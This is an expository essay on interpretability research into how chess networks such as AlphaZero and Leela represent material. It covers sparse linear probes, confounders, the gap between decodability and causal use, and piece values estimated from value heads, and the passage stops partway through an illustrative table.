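Suppose that somewhere in the network, one activation equals the balance when the player to move is ahead, and another equals the deficit when that player is behind. A probe can then recover $M$ with just two weights, 1 and −1, for a penalty of 0.006. An unpenalised probe would do equally well on this layer and on the raw board, but a sparse probe would do much better on this layer, because the network has already added up the pieces there.

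The penalty applies to the size of the weights, so it also depends on the scale of the activations. If all the activations in a layer doubled, the probe could make the same predictions with weights half as large, and the penalty would halve. Activations often grow with depth in networks with skip connections, which could make deeper layers look somewhat more informative than they are. This is a reason not to read much into small differences between layers.

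McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each concept at every layer of every checkpoint they examined, and plotted the scores in "what-when-where plots". The positions and the fitting procedure stay the same, so a change in the score must come from the network's activations. They took the positions from human games because AlphaZero's own games change as it improves.

The plots include two baselines. Layer 0 is the raw input, and training step 0 is a network with random weights. The random network is a necessary baseline because even an untrained AlphaZero turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations per layer, which gives a probe many more combinations to choose from. As a third check, the researchers fitted probes to random targets, and these scored zero everywhere.

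*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, used a stricter control. The concepts it tested were patterns of pieces. For each board with a pattern, the researchers made a comparison board with the same number of pieces by moving the pattern's pieces to random places. They also subtracted a random control's score from the real probe's score. The comparison boards wouldn't work for material, because moving pieces doesn't change the count. An equivalent control would have to match positions on something else, such as how far the game has progressed.

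### The small boards

Hammersborg and Strümke applied the logistic probe to both of their agents, testing for four concepts: having more pieces than the opponent, being in check, being able to capture the opponent's queen, and an available checkmate. The 4×5 agent had trained for 100 rounds of self-play and the 6×6 agent for 400.

There is no archive of human games on such boards, so they generated positions by having their checkpoints play each other, adding random noise to the choice of moves to vary the games. They took a random 10% of the positions, labelled them, and repeated the process until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept. They fitted the probes to 80% of these with $\lambda = 0.01$ and scored them on the other 20%. With random labels, the scores were close to zero in every layer, so the probes weren't simply memorising positions.

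Their data may be easier to classify than AlphaZero's. Weak checkpoints making noisy moves probably lose pieces often, and a probe doesn't need to be very precise to identify which side is ahead when the other has lost half its pieces.

Material advantage was the first concept to become decodable as the 4×5 agent trained. The threat to the queen followed after about 30 rounds and the possible checkmate after about 50. Being in check stayed hard to decode throughout, even though the agent learned to play well. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that material comes first because beginners' games are close to random. A player with more pieces controls more squares, and so is more likely to give checkmate by chance.

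In the 6×6 agent, a probe could decode material advantage even when the weights were still random. Hammersborg and Strümke think this is likely due to the skip connections, which only this agent has, together with its larger size (64 filters per layer, compared with 32 in the 4×5 agent). This fits the derivation above, since a probe can read the count from the parts of the input that the skip connections preserve.

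Still, the two agents differ in board size, number of filters and skip connections, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Training a 6×6 agent without skip connections would help. It is also odd that the possible checkmate could be decoded from the start in the 6×6 agent, because checkmate isn't a weighted sum of the pieces. The probe must have picked up something that tends to accompany it, perhaps that one side has a queen and the other has few pieces left.

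Training made the count easier to read in the 4×5 agent, which suggests that the agent's learning favoured it. For the 6×6 agent, the initial score shows only that the architecture preserves the input, so only an increase above that score could be evidence about learning.

It is also not entirely clear what the probes detected. In a table, Hammersborg and Strümke define the concept as having "more pieces than opponent", and in their discussion they likewise write of the player "holding fewer pieces". In their results, however, they describe it as the ability to compare the "material value" of the two sides, and in the captions they call it a "significant" material advantage without giving a threshold. These definitions would give different labels to some positions, such as the earlier example of a queen against three pawns. An advantage of one pawn may or may not count as significant.

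The paper probably used the definition in the table. If so, the labels treat a queen and a pawn alike, and even a perfect score would not show whether the agents value a queen more than a pawn.

### The same test on Leela

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated the experiment on the full 8×8 board. They used a family of Leela networks with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero, including its 20 layers, and probed twelve checkpoints, most of them from early in training. They again defined material advantage as having more pieces.

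They found a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results for all their concepts. The order of learning was different from the 4×5 board. Being in check was the first concept to become strongly decodable, followed by threats to the queens.

This result is useful because it comes from networks that anyone can download, but it replicates the finding on material only loosely. McGrath and colleagues probed for differences in points and in numbers of pieces, which they scored with $r^2$, while Hammersborg and Strümke scored a yes-or-no question by accuracy. A probe can reliably identify the side with more pieces and still estimate the size of the lead poorly. Hammersborg and Strümke also tried two values of $\lambda$ and reported the better score on the same held-out positions, which inflates their scores, though the effect should be small with only two values to choose from.

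### The simple count in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues tested several versions of material. The simple version uses the conventional point values. They computed it for the player to move, for the opponent, and as the difference between the two, which is the material balance. They sometimes call the simple version a "piece count", although it counts points. Two more versions come from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation.

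| Quantity | Definition | Where a sparse probe can read it |
|---|---|---|
| One side's material | That side's total in conventional points | Every layer, including the input, at every checkpoint |
| Material balance | Own total minus the opponent's | Only after training, and better in deeper layers |
| Stockfish's material term | Piece values that depend on the stage of the game, plus adjustments for the position | Best in an early layer, much worse in late ones |
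| Stockfish's imbalance term | A comparison of how many pieces of each type the sides have, with a bonus for the bishop pair, for example | Best in an early layer, much worse in late ones |

The penalty explains the apparent contradiction between the first two rows. Without it, a probe that can read both totals from the input could also subtract one from the other. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the penalty forces the probe to rely on a limited part of the input or activations. They infer that the later layers of the trained network encode the difference compactly, so the probe reads an actual evaluation of material there instead of adding it up from the locations of the pieces.

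The earlier arithmetic supports them. The exact weights for one side's total add up to 1,328, for a penalty of about 4 at the smallest $\lambda$. But that total falls from 39 points to just a few over a long game. If it typically differs from its average by ten points, its variance is 100, and a penalty of 4 is small compared with the error removed by predicting it. A sparse probe can also estimate the total well from a few squares, since an empty back rank usually means that many pieces have gone. Reading the balance exactly doubles the penalty, and the balance varies far less, so a sparse probe can improve its predictions little until the network has done most of the addition.

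The increase with depth also makes sense, because a convolutional network needs a few layers before a single activation can depend on the whole board. In earlier layers, a probe has to combine partial counts from different areas, and each count adds to the penalty.

The simple difference is the best evidence so far that a chess network computes a material balance, because a sparse probe reads it poorly from the input and equally poorly from an untrained network, but reads it better as the network trains. McGrath and colleagues found matching patterns in a second training run that started from different random weights. The probe could still be reading another quantity that correlates with the balance, and its success doesn't show that later layers use what it reads.

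### Why Stockfish's versions fade

By contrast, the scores for the two Stockfish terms peak at an early layer in well-trained networks and then drop sharply. For the imbalance term, this drop across layers appears after about 100,000 training steps.

The simple material difference becomes easier to read deeper in the network, so the drop doesn't show that AlphaZero discards its material count halfway through. Only the Stockfish versions become harder to read, and they contain more than a count, although McGrath and colleagues call Stockfish's material term "piece count difference" when they discuss the drop. For instance, a bonus for the bishop pair applies only when a side has both bishops, so a weighted sum of the pieces can't reproduce it.

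The evidence for fading is also better for imbalance than for material. In the 2022 journal version of their study, McGrath and colleagues repeat that a probe can read imbalance from early layers but not from the last layer before the heads. The clearest statement that the material term fades is a single sentence in the 2021 version. The journal version adds some confusion, because one caption has "material score" where the matching 2021 caption has "material imbalance score".

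McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. The network may use the information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or it may keep storing it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In either case, they think these quantities probably help later layers compute rather than feeding directly into the move probabilities or the expected result. The journal version also supports this for imbalance, which adds almost nothing when they try to predict the value head's output from several Stockfish terms.

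They also connect the drop to an earlier suggestion, from Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019), that AlphaZero evaluates material imbalances differently from Stockfish. That difference alone can't explain the pattern, because we would then expect mediocre scores in every layer, without an early peak. A combination of the two ideas fits better. Early layers might contain basic information, such as whether each side has both bishops, which a probe could combine using Stockfish's weights. Later layers might keep only AlphaZero's own assessment, from which the probe can no longer recover Stockfish's.

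The penalty could also be responsible. If late layers spread the imbalance over many activations, a sparse probe would miss it even though a weighted sum could recover it. McGrath and colleagues raise this possibility for Stockfish's "threats" term, which also fades, and it applies equally here. Refitting the late-layer probes with a much smaller $\lambda$ would be a simple test. If the scores recovered, the information would still be present in linear form, and neither of the other two explanations would be needed.

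Many studies of neural networks examine only the last layer, and McGrath and colleagues warn that this can miss important information. Because of the drop, such a study of AlphaZero would have found little trace of imbalance, although a probe can read it several layers earlier.

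## Why a readable count may not be a used count

Suppose a probe reads the material balance from one layer of a chess network and gets a high score. To conclude that the network uses material as people do, we need four claims to be true:

1. The count is decodable. A probe can predict the balance from the activations in positions that weren't used to fit it.
2. The network computes the count. Some layer adds up the pieces, instead of just passing the board along for the probe to add up.
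3. The output depends on the count. If the count inside the network were different, the move probabilities or the expected result would be different too.
4. The output treats the count as a forecast of who will win. A bigger lead raises the leading player's expected result.

Each claim needs its own test. The probe's score on new positions tests whether the count is decodable. To test whether the network computes it, we can compare that score with the scores for the raw board and for an untrained network. This comparison matters because a probe could decode material from Hammersborg and Strümke's 6×6 agent before the agent was trained. To test whether the output depends on the count, we have to change the count and see whether the output changes. The claim about forecasting also requires the output to move in the right direction.

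### Four networks with the same count

Four hypothetical networks have identical layers up to a point where a single activation $u$ equals the material balance of the player to move. They differ only in what the remaining layers do with $u$. Each outputs probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, as Leela does.

- The forecasting network turns $u$ into an expected score with the logistic curve for computer games, $E(u) = 1/(1 + 10^{-u/4})$.
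- The reversing network does the same with $-u$.
- The ignoring network gives an expected score of 50% whatever $u$ is.
- The decisiveness network uses only the size of $u$. It puts the chance that somebody wins at $|2E(u) - 1|$ and splits that chance equally between the players.

Here are their outputs for four positions:

| Balance $u$ | Forecasting | Reversing | Ignoring | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
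| +3 | 85% | 15% | 50% | 50%, with a 70% chance that somebody wins |
| +1 | 64% | 36% | 50% | 50%, with a 28% chance that somebody wins |
| −1 | 36% | 64% | 50% | 50%, with a 28% chance that somebody wins |
| −3 | 15% | 85% | 50% | 50%, with a 70% chance that somebody wins |

Now fit a linear probe to $u$ in these positions, with a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$. The average of $u^2$ is 5, so the best weight $w$ minimises

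$$5(1 - w)^2 + 0.01\,w$$

which gives $w = 0.999$ and $r^2 = 0.999999$. This calculation contains the activation and the true balance but not the output. The probe therefore gets the same weight and the same score in all four networks.

Only the forecasting network satisfies all four claims. The ignoring network's output doesn't depend on the count, and the other two networks' outputs depend on it in a different way from a player's judgement. The ignoring and decisiveness networks also have the same expected score in every position. If their value heads gave a single number, as AlphaZero's does, both would always give 0, and we couldn't tell them apart by their outputs either.

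### A game in which material loses

The reversing network would play chess terribly, but it would suit losing chess, in which a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. Captures are compulsory, and the king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can take.

Suppose we trained a network of AlphaZero's design on this game, with the same piece planes as input. The definition of the material balance wouldn't change, because McGrath and colleagues define every concept as a function of the network's input, and the input doesn't include the aim of the game. A probe could succeed just as it does in ordinary chess. The network might even learn a compact count during training, since it would help to know which side has more left to give away. But a big lead in material would now usually be bad news for the player who has it. (Not always, because a player with few pieces also has few moves to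 choose from.)

A researcher who knew only the probe's score for material couldn't tell which of the two games the network had learned. The label "material advantage" makes this easy to miss, because Hammersborg and Strümke's definition requires only that one side has more pieces. Having more pieces is an advantage because of the rules of ordinary chess, and the probe doesn't detect that it is one.

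### What else the probe may have found

So far the activation has been the balance itself. In a real network, the probe may instead have found a confounder, another quantity that tends to rise and fall with the balance. McGrath and colleagues treat a high score as only a proxy for the presence of a concept, partly for this reason.

A network might use mobility, the number of moves available to a side, instead of a material count. The average number of squares that a knight, bishop, rook or queen can reach on an empty board closely tracks its point value (linear fit, $r^2 = 0.95$). The match would be looser in real positions, which are more crowded, but a network that only added up mobility would still often give the right answer about material.

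Hammersborg and Strümke think having more pieces helps a weak agent win because the extra pieces let it control more squares. If they are right, a network could learn to represent the number of squares each side controls without ever counting the pieces.

A dataset can contain such a confounder even if it has equal numbers of yes and no positions. Take 1,000 positions, with the player to move ahead in material in 500 and behind in the other 500. Suppose the side with more material also controls more squares in 900 of the 1,000. If a layer represented only which side controls more squares, a probe could still identify the side with more material with 90% accuracy, or a score of 0.8 after the correction for guessing. New positions from the same kind of games would give the same score, because the two quantities are correlated there too. To detect the confounder, we would need a dataset in which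 the side with more material controls fewer squares half of the time. The probe's score would fall to 0 on that dataset.

The phase of the game is a confounder for some material concepts but not others. Each side's total material falls as the game goes on, and AlphaZero's input includes a move counter, so a probe for one side's total could get a decent score partly from the counter. A probe for the material balance couldn't do this, because the move number doesn't show which side is ahead. The counter could still help a probe estimate the size of the lead if large leads are more common late in the game.

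A less obvious confounder is the network's own estimate of who is winning. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to the total score of Stockfish 8, which combines material with everything else in the handcrafted evaluation. From 64,000 training steps onwards, these probes reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten of AlphaZero's 20 layers. The middle of the network therefore already contains information about who stands better, which surely correlates with the material balance and might explain part of the rise in the material score in deeper layers. The material probe would then be detecting an evaluation based partly on things other than material.

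A probe's mistakes can help expose a confounder. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of positions where their probe for the Stockfish score made its largest errors. In twelve of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. The probe had apparently detected the possible capture, which Stockfish handles through search. The same check would work for material. If the largest errors came from positions where the side with fewer pieces is more mobile, we should suspect that the probe reads mobility.

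Experiments can separate some of these quantities, but not all. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its own king to check. We can't change whether the opponent can capture this queen without also changing other facts about the position. Taking a knight off the board also removes its control over squares. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a related problem, the Rashomon effect. If removing either of two properties from a network has the same effect on its behaviour, we can't tell from the experiment which one explains that behaviour.

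### What networks encode without using

Probes became widely used in research on language, where the main criticism of them also arose. A probe's score can't show whether the network's predictions involve the property being probed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the separate training of the network and the probe, since the network's original task plays no further role once researchers have recorded the activations. According to Belinkov, early studies largely assumed that the predictions did involve the property.

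Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless to them. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one experiment, they kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the answer. They then probed the trained network for tense on other sentences. For one type of network, the probe identified the tense with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the same type of network was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%.

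The control wasn't perfect. Ravichander and colleagues' automatic labels for tense agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. But this seems unlikely to explain the nearly identical scores. Much of the information came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the start of the network. Another project had already trained these on a different task. When the team started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy in a comparable network fell from 82% to 61%, which is still better than guessing.

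A chess network's piece planes, like the embeddings, supply information whether or not the task needs it. The equivalent experiment would be to train a network only on positions with level material and then probe it on unbalanced ones. Because the material balance would never vary in training, it could not help the network predict results. An unpenalised probe might still recover the balance from the parts of the board that the skip connections preserve.

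Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe can decode. In *Amnesic Probing*, they took BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and erased one grammatical property at a time from its activations. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing this property had almost no effect on BERT's word predictions, which stayed at 94% accuracy. A probe could also decode parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 92% accuracy, but erasing them cut BERT's prediction accuracy to 62%. Erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.

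Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it. Six is too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the individual cases are better evidence than the overall statistic. The finding that BERT did not use phrase boundaries applies only to the layer and task tested. It concerns the activations just before the output, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. BERT's input also included the words it was predicting. When those words were hidden, as they are in training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%.

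A probe can also read a mixture of information that the network uses and information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a network's activations into many features and ranked them twice, by importance to a probe and by influence on the output. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed the output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe. A material probe could likewise combine a count that affects the value head with information about the board that has no further effect.

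Some evidence does link what a probe can read to what a network uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, which made the model better at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects. They concluded that probes can find features that a network uses. Belinkov also reports a finding by Lovering and colleagues that the more easily a property can be extracted, the more a model's predictions tend to agree with it. A good probe score therefore makes it more likely, in some settings, that the network uses the property, but doesn't establish this by itself.

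### Reasons to expect that the count is used

In ordinary chess, there is a good argument that training would get rid of the ignoring and reversing networks. AlphaZero's training makes $(z - v)^2$ small, where $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the value head's estimate. For positions with a given material balance, and one estimate $v$ for all of them, the average of this error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(z) + (\bar{z} - v)^2$$

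where $\bar{z}$ is the average result. Suppose players who are three points ahead score 85%, which makes $\bar{z}$ about 0.70. The forecasting network outputs 0.70 and adds nothing to the unavoidable first term. The ignoring and decisiveness networks output 0 and add about 0.5. The reversing network outputs −0.70 and adds almost 2. Training has a strong incentive to move all of them towards the forecasting network. Hammersborg and Strümke's best guess, that their agents connect material with winning, rests on this kind of reasoning.

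The argument shows that a well-trained value head should give higher estimates, on average, to players with more material. It doesn't show that these estimates come from the count found by the probe. The error depends only on $v$ and $z$, so a network that gets the same estimates from mobility has the same error. The argument is also about averages, so it doesn't establish how the network treats a player who gave up a rook for a strong attack.

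It is weaker still for the 4×5 agent, which draws nearly all its games by the end of training. Since $z$ is then almost always 0, ignoring the count barely worsens its value predictions in the positions it usually meets. The agent may have learned the count early on, when its games were close to random and pieces decided them, and kept it after it was no longer much use. Testing this would require comparing how the value head responds to extra pieces at early and late checkpoints.

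A compact material count becomes readable in AlphaZero only with training, which is a second argument that the network uses it. It would be odd for training to build a count with no purpose, particularly as the training formula penalises large weights. Weights that only computed an unused number would increase the penalty without reducing the error.

This is some evidence, though not strong, that the network uses the count. The same weights may also serve other computations, and the count could be a by-product of those. Ravichander and colleagues found, in artificial data, that networks can encode a property well above chance even when it is random noise for their task. They didn't test for the compactness that makes the AlphaZero result striking, so the two findings are compatible. Even if the compact count has a function, we don't know which one. It might help to predict draws or choose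 trades, and a network trained to play losing chess could develop the same code.

This argument has some support from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* combined probes with behavioural tests, which are positions that the agent can win only by using a particular concept. One concept is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two possible links between them, so that if the opponent blocks one, the player can complete the other. By the end of training, a version of AlphaZero both encoded and used all the helpful concepts like this one. It did worse on "dead" cells, where a move by either player can't affect the result. These were harder to decode with probes, and the agent still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests.

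In Hex, the concepts that are easier to decode are also the ones the agent uses better. The researchers didn't check whether the agent goes wrong on the boards where it encodes a concept wrongly, and they say they haven't shown a causal link. Material would also be harder to test this way than a bridge, because blocking and linking are specific moves, while a lead in material rarely requires any one move.

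### A low score doesn't rule out use

A probe's failure also doesn't prove that a network doesn't use material, because every probe can detect only some kinds of encoding. Elazar and colleagues do draw this kind of conclusion when they write that if a probe's accuracy is no better than chance, the model can't be using the information.

A sparse probe reads the material balance poorly from AlphaZero's input, yet anything the network does with material has to start from that input. The network can therefore depend entirely on a layer for its information about material even when the probe's score there is low.

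Even an unpenalised linear probe can miss a count completely. Suppose a layer has one activation $W$ for White's material balance and another, $t$, which is 1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is. The balance for the player to move is $M = Wt$:

| White's balance $W$ | Side to move $t$ | Balance of the player to move $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | +3 |
| +3 | −1 | −3 |
| −3 | +1 | −3 |
| −3 | −1 | +3 |

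If these four cases are equally common, no weighted sum of $W$ and $t$ beats predicting 0 every time, so $r^2 = 0$. But the next layers could reverse the sign of $W$ when Black is to move and base the expected result entirely on the resulting number. A probe would find the count again in a later layer, once the network had combined $W$ and $t$. Davies and Khakzar note that there is less reason to expect linear codes in early and middle layers, because only the last layer has to present the answer in a form a simple output can read. A low score in one layer is therefore weak evidence compared with low scores in every layer.

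Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a real network that counts. They trained a 12-layer image transformer to count one to ten black shapes, which it did perfectly. The network has a set of activations for each patch of the image and another set for a summary unit, which determines the answer. To find out which activations matter, they copied some of them from the network's run on one image into its run on another.

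One test used an image with two objects and a copy of it with one object removed. In the middle layers, copying the remaining object's activations from the two-object run to the one-object run changed the answer from one to two, although probes could read the count only poorly from the object patches there. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer, apparently because the summary unit had already received the information it needed.

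Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. With more objects, copying often moved the answer towards the right number without reaching it. The middle layers therefore seem to hold only a rough count, but it was enough to change the network's answer.

A chess network might also use material without having a separate count. It could start with the value of each piece on its particular square, adjust that value for the surrounding pieces, and add the results into a single estimate of who is winning. That estimate could respond to extra pieces much as a player's does. Losing a knight would lower it by about as much as losing three pawns, and a queen would be worth far more than a rook. But a probe could fail to find the material balance in any layer, because the network never separates the value of the pieces from the value of their positions.

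## Comparing the network's verdicts with the material balance

We can test how a network's output depends on material without looking inside the network. We can record the value head's estimates for many positions and work out which piece values best reproduce them. We can also compare its estimates for two positions that differ by a single piece. Both methods work even if the network has no separate material count.

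### Piece values from the value head

McGrath and colleagues estimated piece values from AlphaZero's value head. For each position, they counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move had than the opponent, and predicted the value head's output $v$ with

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\bigl(w_P\,\Delta P + w_N\,\Delta N + w_B\,\Delta B + w_R\,\Delta R + w_Q\,\Delta Q + b\bigr)$$

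They fitted the weights to 100,000 positions from human games by minimising the average absolute error, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n |\hat{v}_n - v_n|$.

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and +1, and AlphaZero's value head ends with the same function. It is also the logistic curve in different units. If we convert the prediction to an expected score, $E = (1 + \hat{v})/2$, the formula becomes

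$$\log\frac{E}{1-E} = 2\,\bigl(w_P\,\Delta P + w_N\,\Delta N + w_B\,\Delta B + w_R\,\Delta R + w_Q\,\Delta Q + b\bigr)$$

This is close to Pav's model of human games, but it uses the network's forecast instead of the game's result. The weights are therefore on the log-odds scale, and we can divide each by the pawn's weight to compare them with the traditional piece values of 1-3-3-5-9.

McGrath and colleagues used only positions where the players had different numbers of at least one type of piece. When all five differences are zero, the prediction is $\tanh(b)$ whatever the weights are, so such positions provide no information about piece values.

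They don't describe removing positions in the middle of an exchange, as Pav did. If the value head doesn't count a knight that the opponent is about to win back, such positions lower the knight's weight. A network that handles exchanges well could therefore get lower weights from this data than from quiet positions alone.

The absolute error also affects the weights. Take ten invented positions in which the player to move is a knight ahead. In nine of them the value head gives +0.6, and in the tenth, where that player is about to be checkmated, it gives −0.6. A single prediction for all ten has the smallest squared error at the average, +0.48, and the smallest absolute error at the median, +0.6. Squared error would make the knight's weight about a quarter smaller. Absolute error gives the knight's value in a typical position, but the exception then has no effect on the fit.

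McGrath and colleagues chose absolute error because they found that squared error "systematically underestimated piece weights". If they were comparing the weights with the conventional values, their choice made agreement with those values a bit more likely.

The weights approached the conventional values after about 128,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues confirmed this in the journal version of their study, which covers three training runs. Both versions plot the weights over training, and the plots show the general agreement but are not precise enough to compare decimals.

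This is good evidence for two of the marks of human use, that more material raises the expected result and that the pieces have roughly the conventional weights. Of the four hypothetical networks with the same internal count, only the forecasting network would show both. The reversing network would get negative weights, and the ignoring and decisiveness networks would get weights of zero. A network that only counted pieces would get five equal weights.

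The regression can't show that each further point of material adds less to the expected score, because tanh builds this into the prediction. We could check it by grouping positions by material balance and seeing whether the average estimates follow the tanh curve.

### Piece values from AlphaZero's games

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* gives exact figures from a similar calculation. It uses the same formula but fits it to the results of games instead of the value head's estimates, and it uses squared error. The data come from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about one second per move. The study also trained a separate AlphaZero, with the same settings, for each of nine variants of chess. These are the values for ordinary chess and three of the variants, with a pawn counting as 1 in each game:

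| Game | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can advance two squares at any time | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In ordinary chess, AlphaZero's value for the rook differs most from the conventional one, at 13% above it. *The Value of Chess Squares* (2023) quotes a Lichess study with values of 4.93 for the rook, well below AlphaZero's, and 3.28 for the bishop, almost the same as AlphaZero's. As in Pav's model, the difference in value between the bishop and the knight may include the value of the bishop pair.

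The piece values differ between variants, which suggests that neither the method nor the network's design favours 1-3-3-5-9. The other pieces are worth fewer pawns when pawns can do more. When pawns can move sideways, for example, a knight or bishop is worth about two of them, and the researchers often saw AlphaZero make that trade. Unlike the probe in the losing-chess example, this method gives results that depend on what wins in each game.

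These figures measure what the pieces were worth in AlphaZero's games, which differs slightly from the values implied by the value head's estimates, because a search also helped to choose the moves. The two sets of values should be similar, because training pushes the value head's estimate towards the average result, and the regression on the value head suggests that they are. The researchers call the values approximate because self-play games tend to last longer than human games and are less varied.

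### Material comes first in training

McGrath and colleagues fitted a second formula to the value head, using six terms from Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation instead of the piece differences. The terms are material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space (roughly, the territory a side controls). They divided each term by its standard deviation, so each weight shows the effect of a typical difference in that term. Without this step, a term measured in larger numbers would get a smaller weight simply because of its scale.

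Material mattered first, from about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. Space had a low weight and appeared late, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

The journal version gives earlier starting dates. With three training runs, McGrath and colleagues could test whether each weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space already did at 2,000 steps, but those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after 8,000. These dates are compatible with the later ones in the other version because a weight can be reliably above zero while it is still tiny. In both versions, they report that AlphaZero acquired most of its knowledge of material between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and refined it later.

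We can also use the second formula to check part of the mark about compensation. Suppose the fitted weights were 0.6 for material and 0.2 for king safety (both invented). A player who was behind in material by one standard deviation would then need an advantage of three standard deviations in king safety to make up for it. If both weights are positive, an advantage in one can, on average, offset a deficit in the other in the value head's estimate. This doesn't show whether the network evaluates any particular attack correctly.

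Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, looked at 100 games from each of three matches between checkpoints and described how the checkpoints' play differed. He did this before seeing the regressions.

| Match (training steps) | Result for the later checkpoint | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 | Won all 100 games | The earlier checkpoint had a crude understanding of material and lost pieces in bad exchanges. The later one had a solid grasp of it. |
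| 32,000 against 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The earlier checkpoint underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. |
| 64,000 against 128,000 | 52 wins, 8 losses | The later checkpoint was better at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material. |

(For the last match, the paper also gives 20 draws, which adds up to only 80 games, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.)

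Kramnik's assessment and the regressions both indicate that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety. Kramnik found that it had a solid grasp of material at 32,000 training steps, while the piece weights reached conventional values only at about 128,000. These findings are compatible because a program can win exchanges against a weak opponent even if its piece values are still somewhat inaccurate.

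His assessment also covers whether AlphaZero makes good exchanges and responds well to sacrifices, which the value regressions leave out. But he judged whole games, in which AlphaZero normally searches before moving, so the improvement may not come from the network alone. A better value head also improves the search, so it is hard to separate their effects by studying games.

### Positions that differ by one piece

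In the regressions, positions with an extra knight differ from those without one in many other ways. We can avoid most of these other differences by comparing a position with a copy of itself that has one piece missing.

David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016) did this in *DeepChess* with a network that takes two positions and outputs which one is better for White. They trained it on pairs of positions from games between computers, one from a game White won and one from a game White lost. Like Pav, they left out positions where the next move was a capture.

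David and colleagues then made pairs of nearly identical positions by hand. Some differed only by a missing piece, and others had a more complex imbalance, such as a rook against a knight and a bishop. They report that the network had learned all the basic piece values, but they don't give the number of pairs or the success rate.

Even a perfect score on these examples would be limited evidence that the network uses material as people do, because a network that only counted pieces would give the same answers. It would prefer the position with no piece missing, and it would prefer a knight and a bishop (two pieces, six points) to a rook (one piece, five points). A queen against three pawns would be a better test, because the side with fewer pieces has more points.

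In many cases, DeepChess selected a position with one or two fewer pawns but better attacking chances. This suggests that compensation can outweigh material in its comparisons, as it can in players' judgements. However, the network only compares two positions, so its output doesn't directly measure how much a missing piece lowers the expected score.

### A version with numbers

A network with a value head can tell us this. Here is how the test would work for a knight:

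1. Choose a quiet position with level material.
2. Remove one of the knights of the player to move.
3. Check that the new position is legal and still quiet. If not, discard the pair.
4. Run the network once on each position, without search, and convert both estimates to log-odds.
5. Record the difference, and repeat with other positions and other pieces.

Removing a piece can make a position illegal by exposing a king. Suppose a White knight stands between the White king and a Black rook. If we remove the knight on Black's turn, Black could capture the king, which can't happen in a legal game. If we remove it on White's turn, the position is legal but not quiet, because White is in check. Removing a piece can also open a line for a winning capture or a checkmate, and a short search by a conventional engine could catch most of these cases.

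*PAWN*, which measured piece values with Stockfish, skipped illegal positions. These and some inconsistent engine results made up only about 1% of its measurements. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, instead let the other player move, and counted the position as a draw if it was still illegal. That would be a bad choice here, because an arbitrary draw could hide the effect of a missing piece. Discarding the pair is safer, although the test will then include fewer pieces that shield a king.

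The input to AlphaZero and Leela also contains the seven preceding positions, so removing the knight only from the current position would give the network a history in which a knight suddenly vanishes. We should therefore fill the history in the same neutral way for both positions in a pair, for example by repeating each position in all eight places.

With AlphaZero's value head, the log-odds are

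$$\log\frac{E}{1-E} = \log\frac{1+v}{1-v}$$

For Leela, $E$ is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The table uses invented figures to show what the results could look like for one position.

| Removed piece | Value head | Expected score | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds | Worth in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.05 | 52.5% | +0.10 | – | – |
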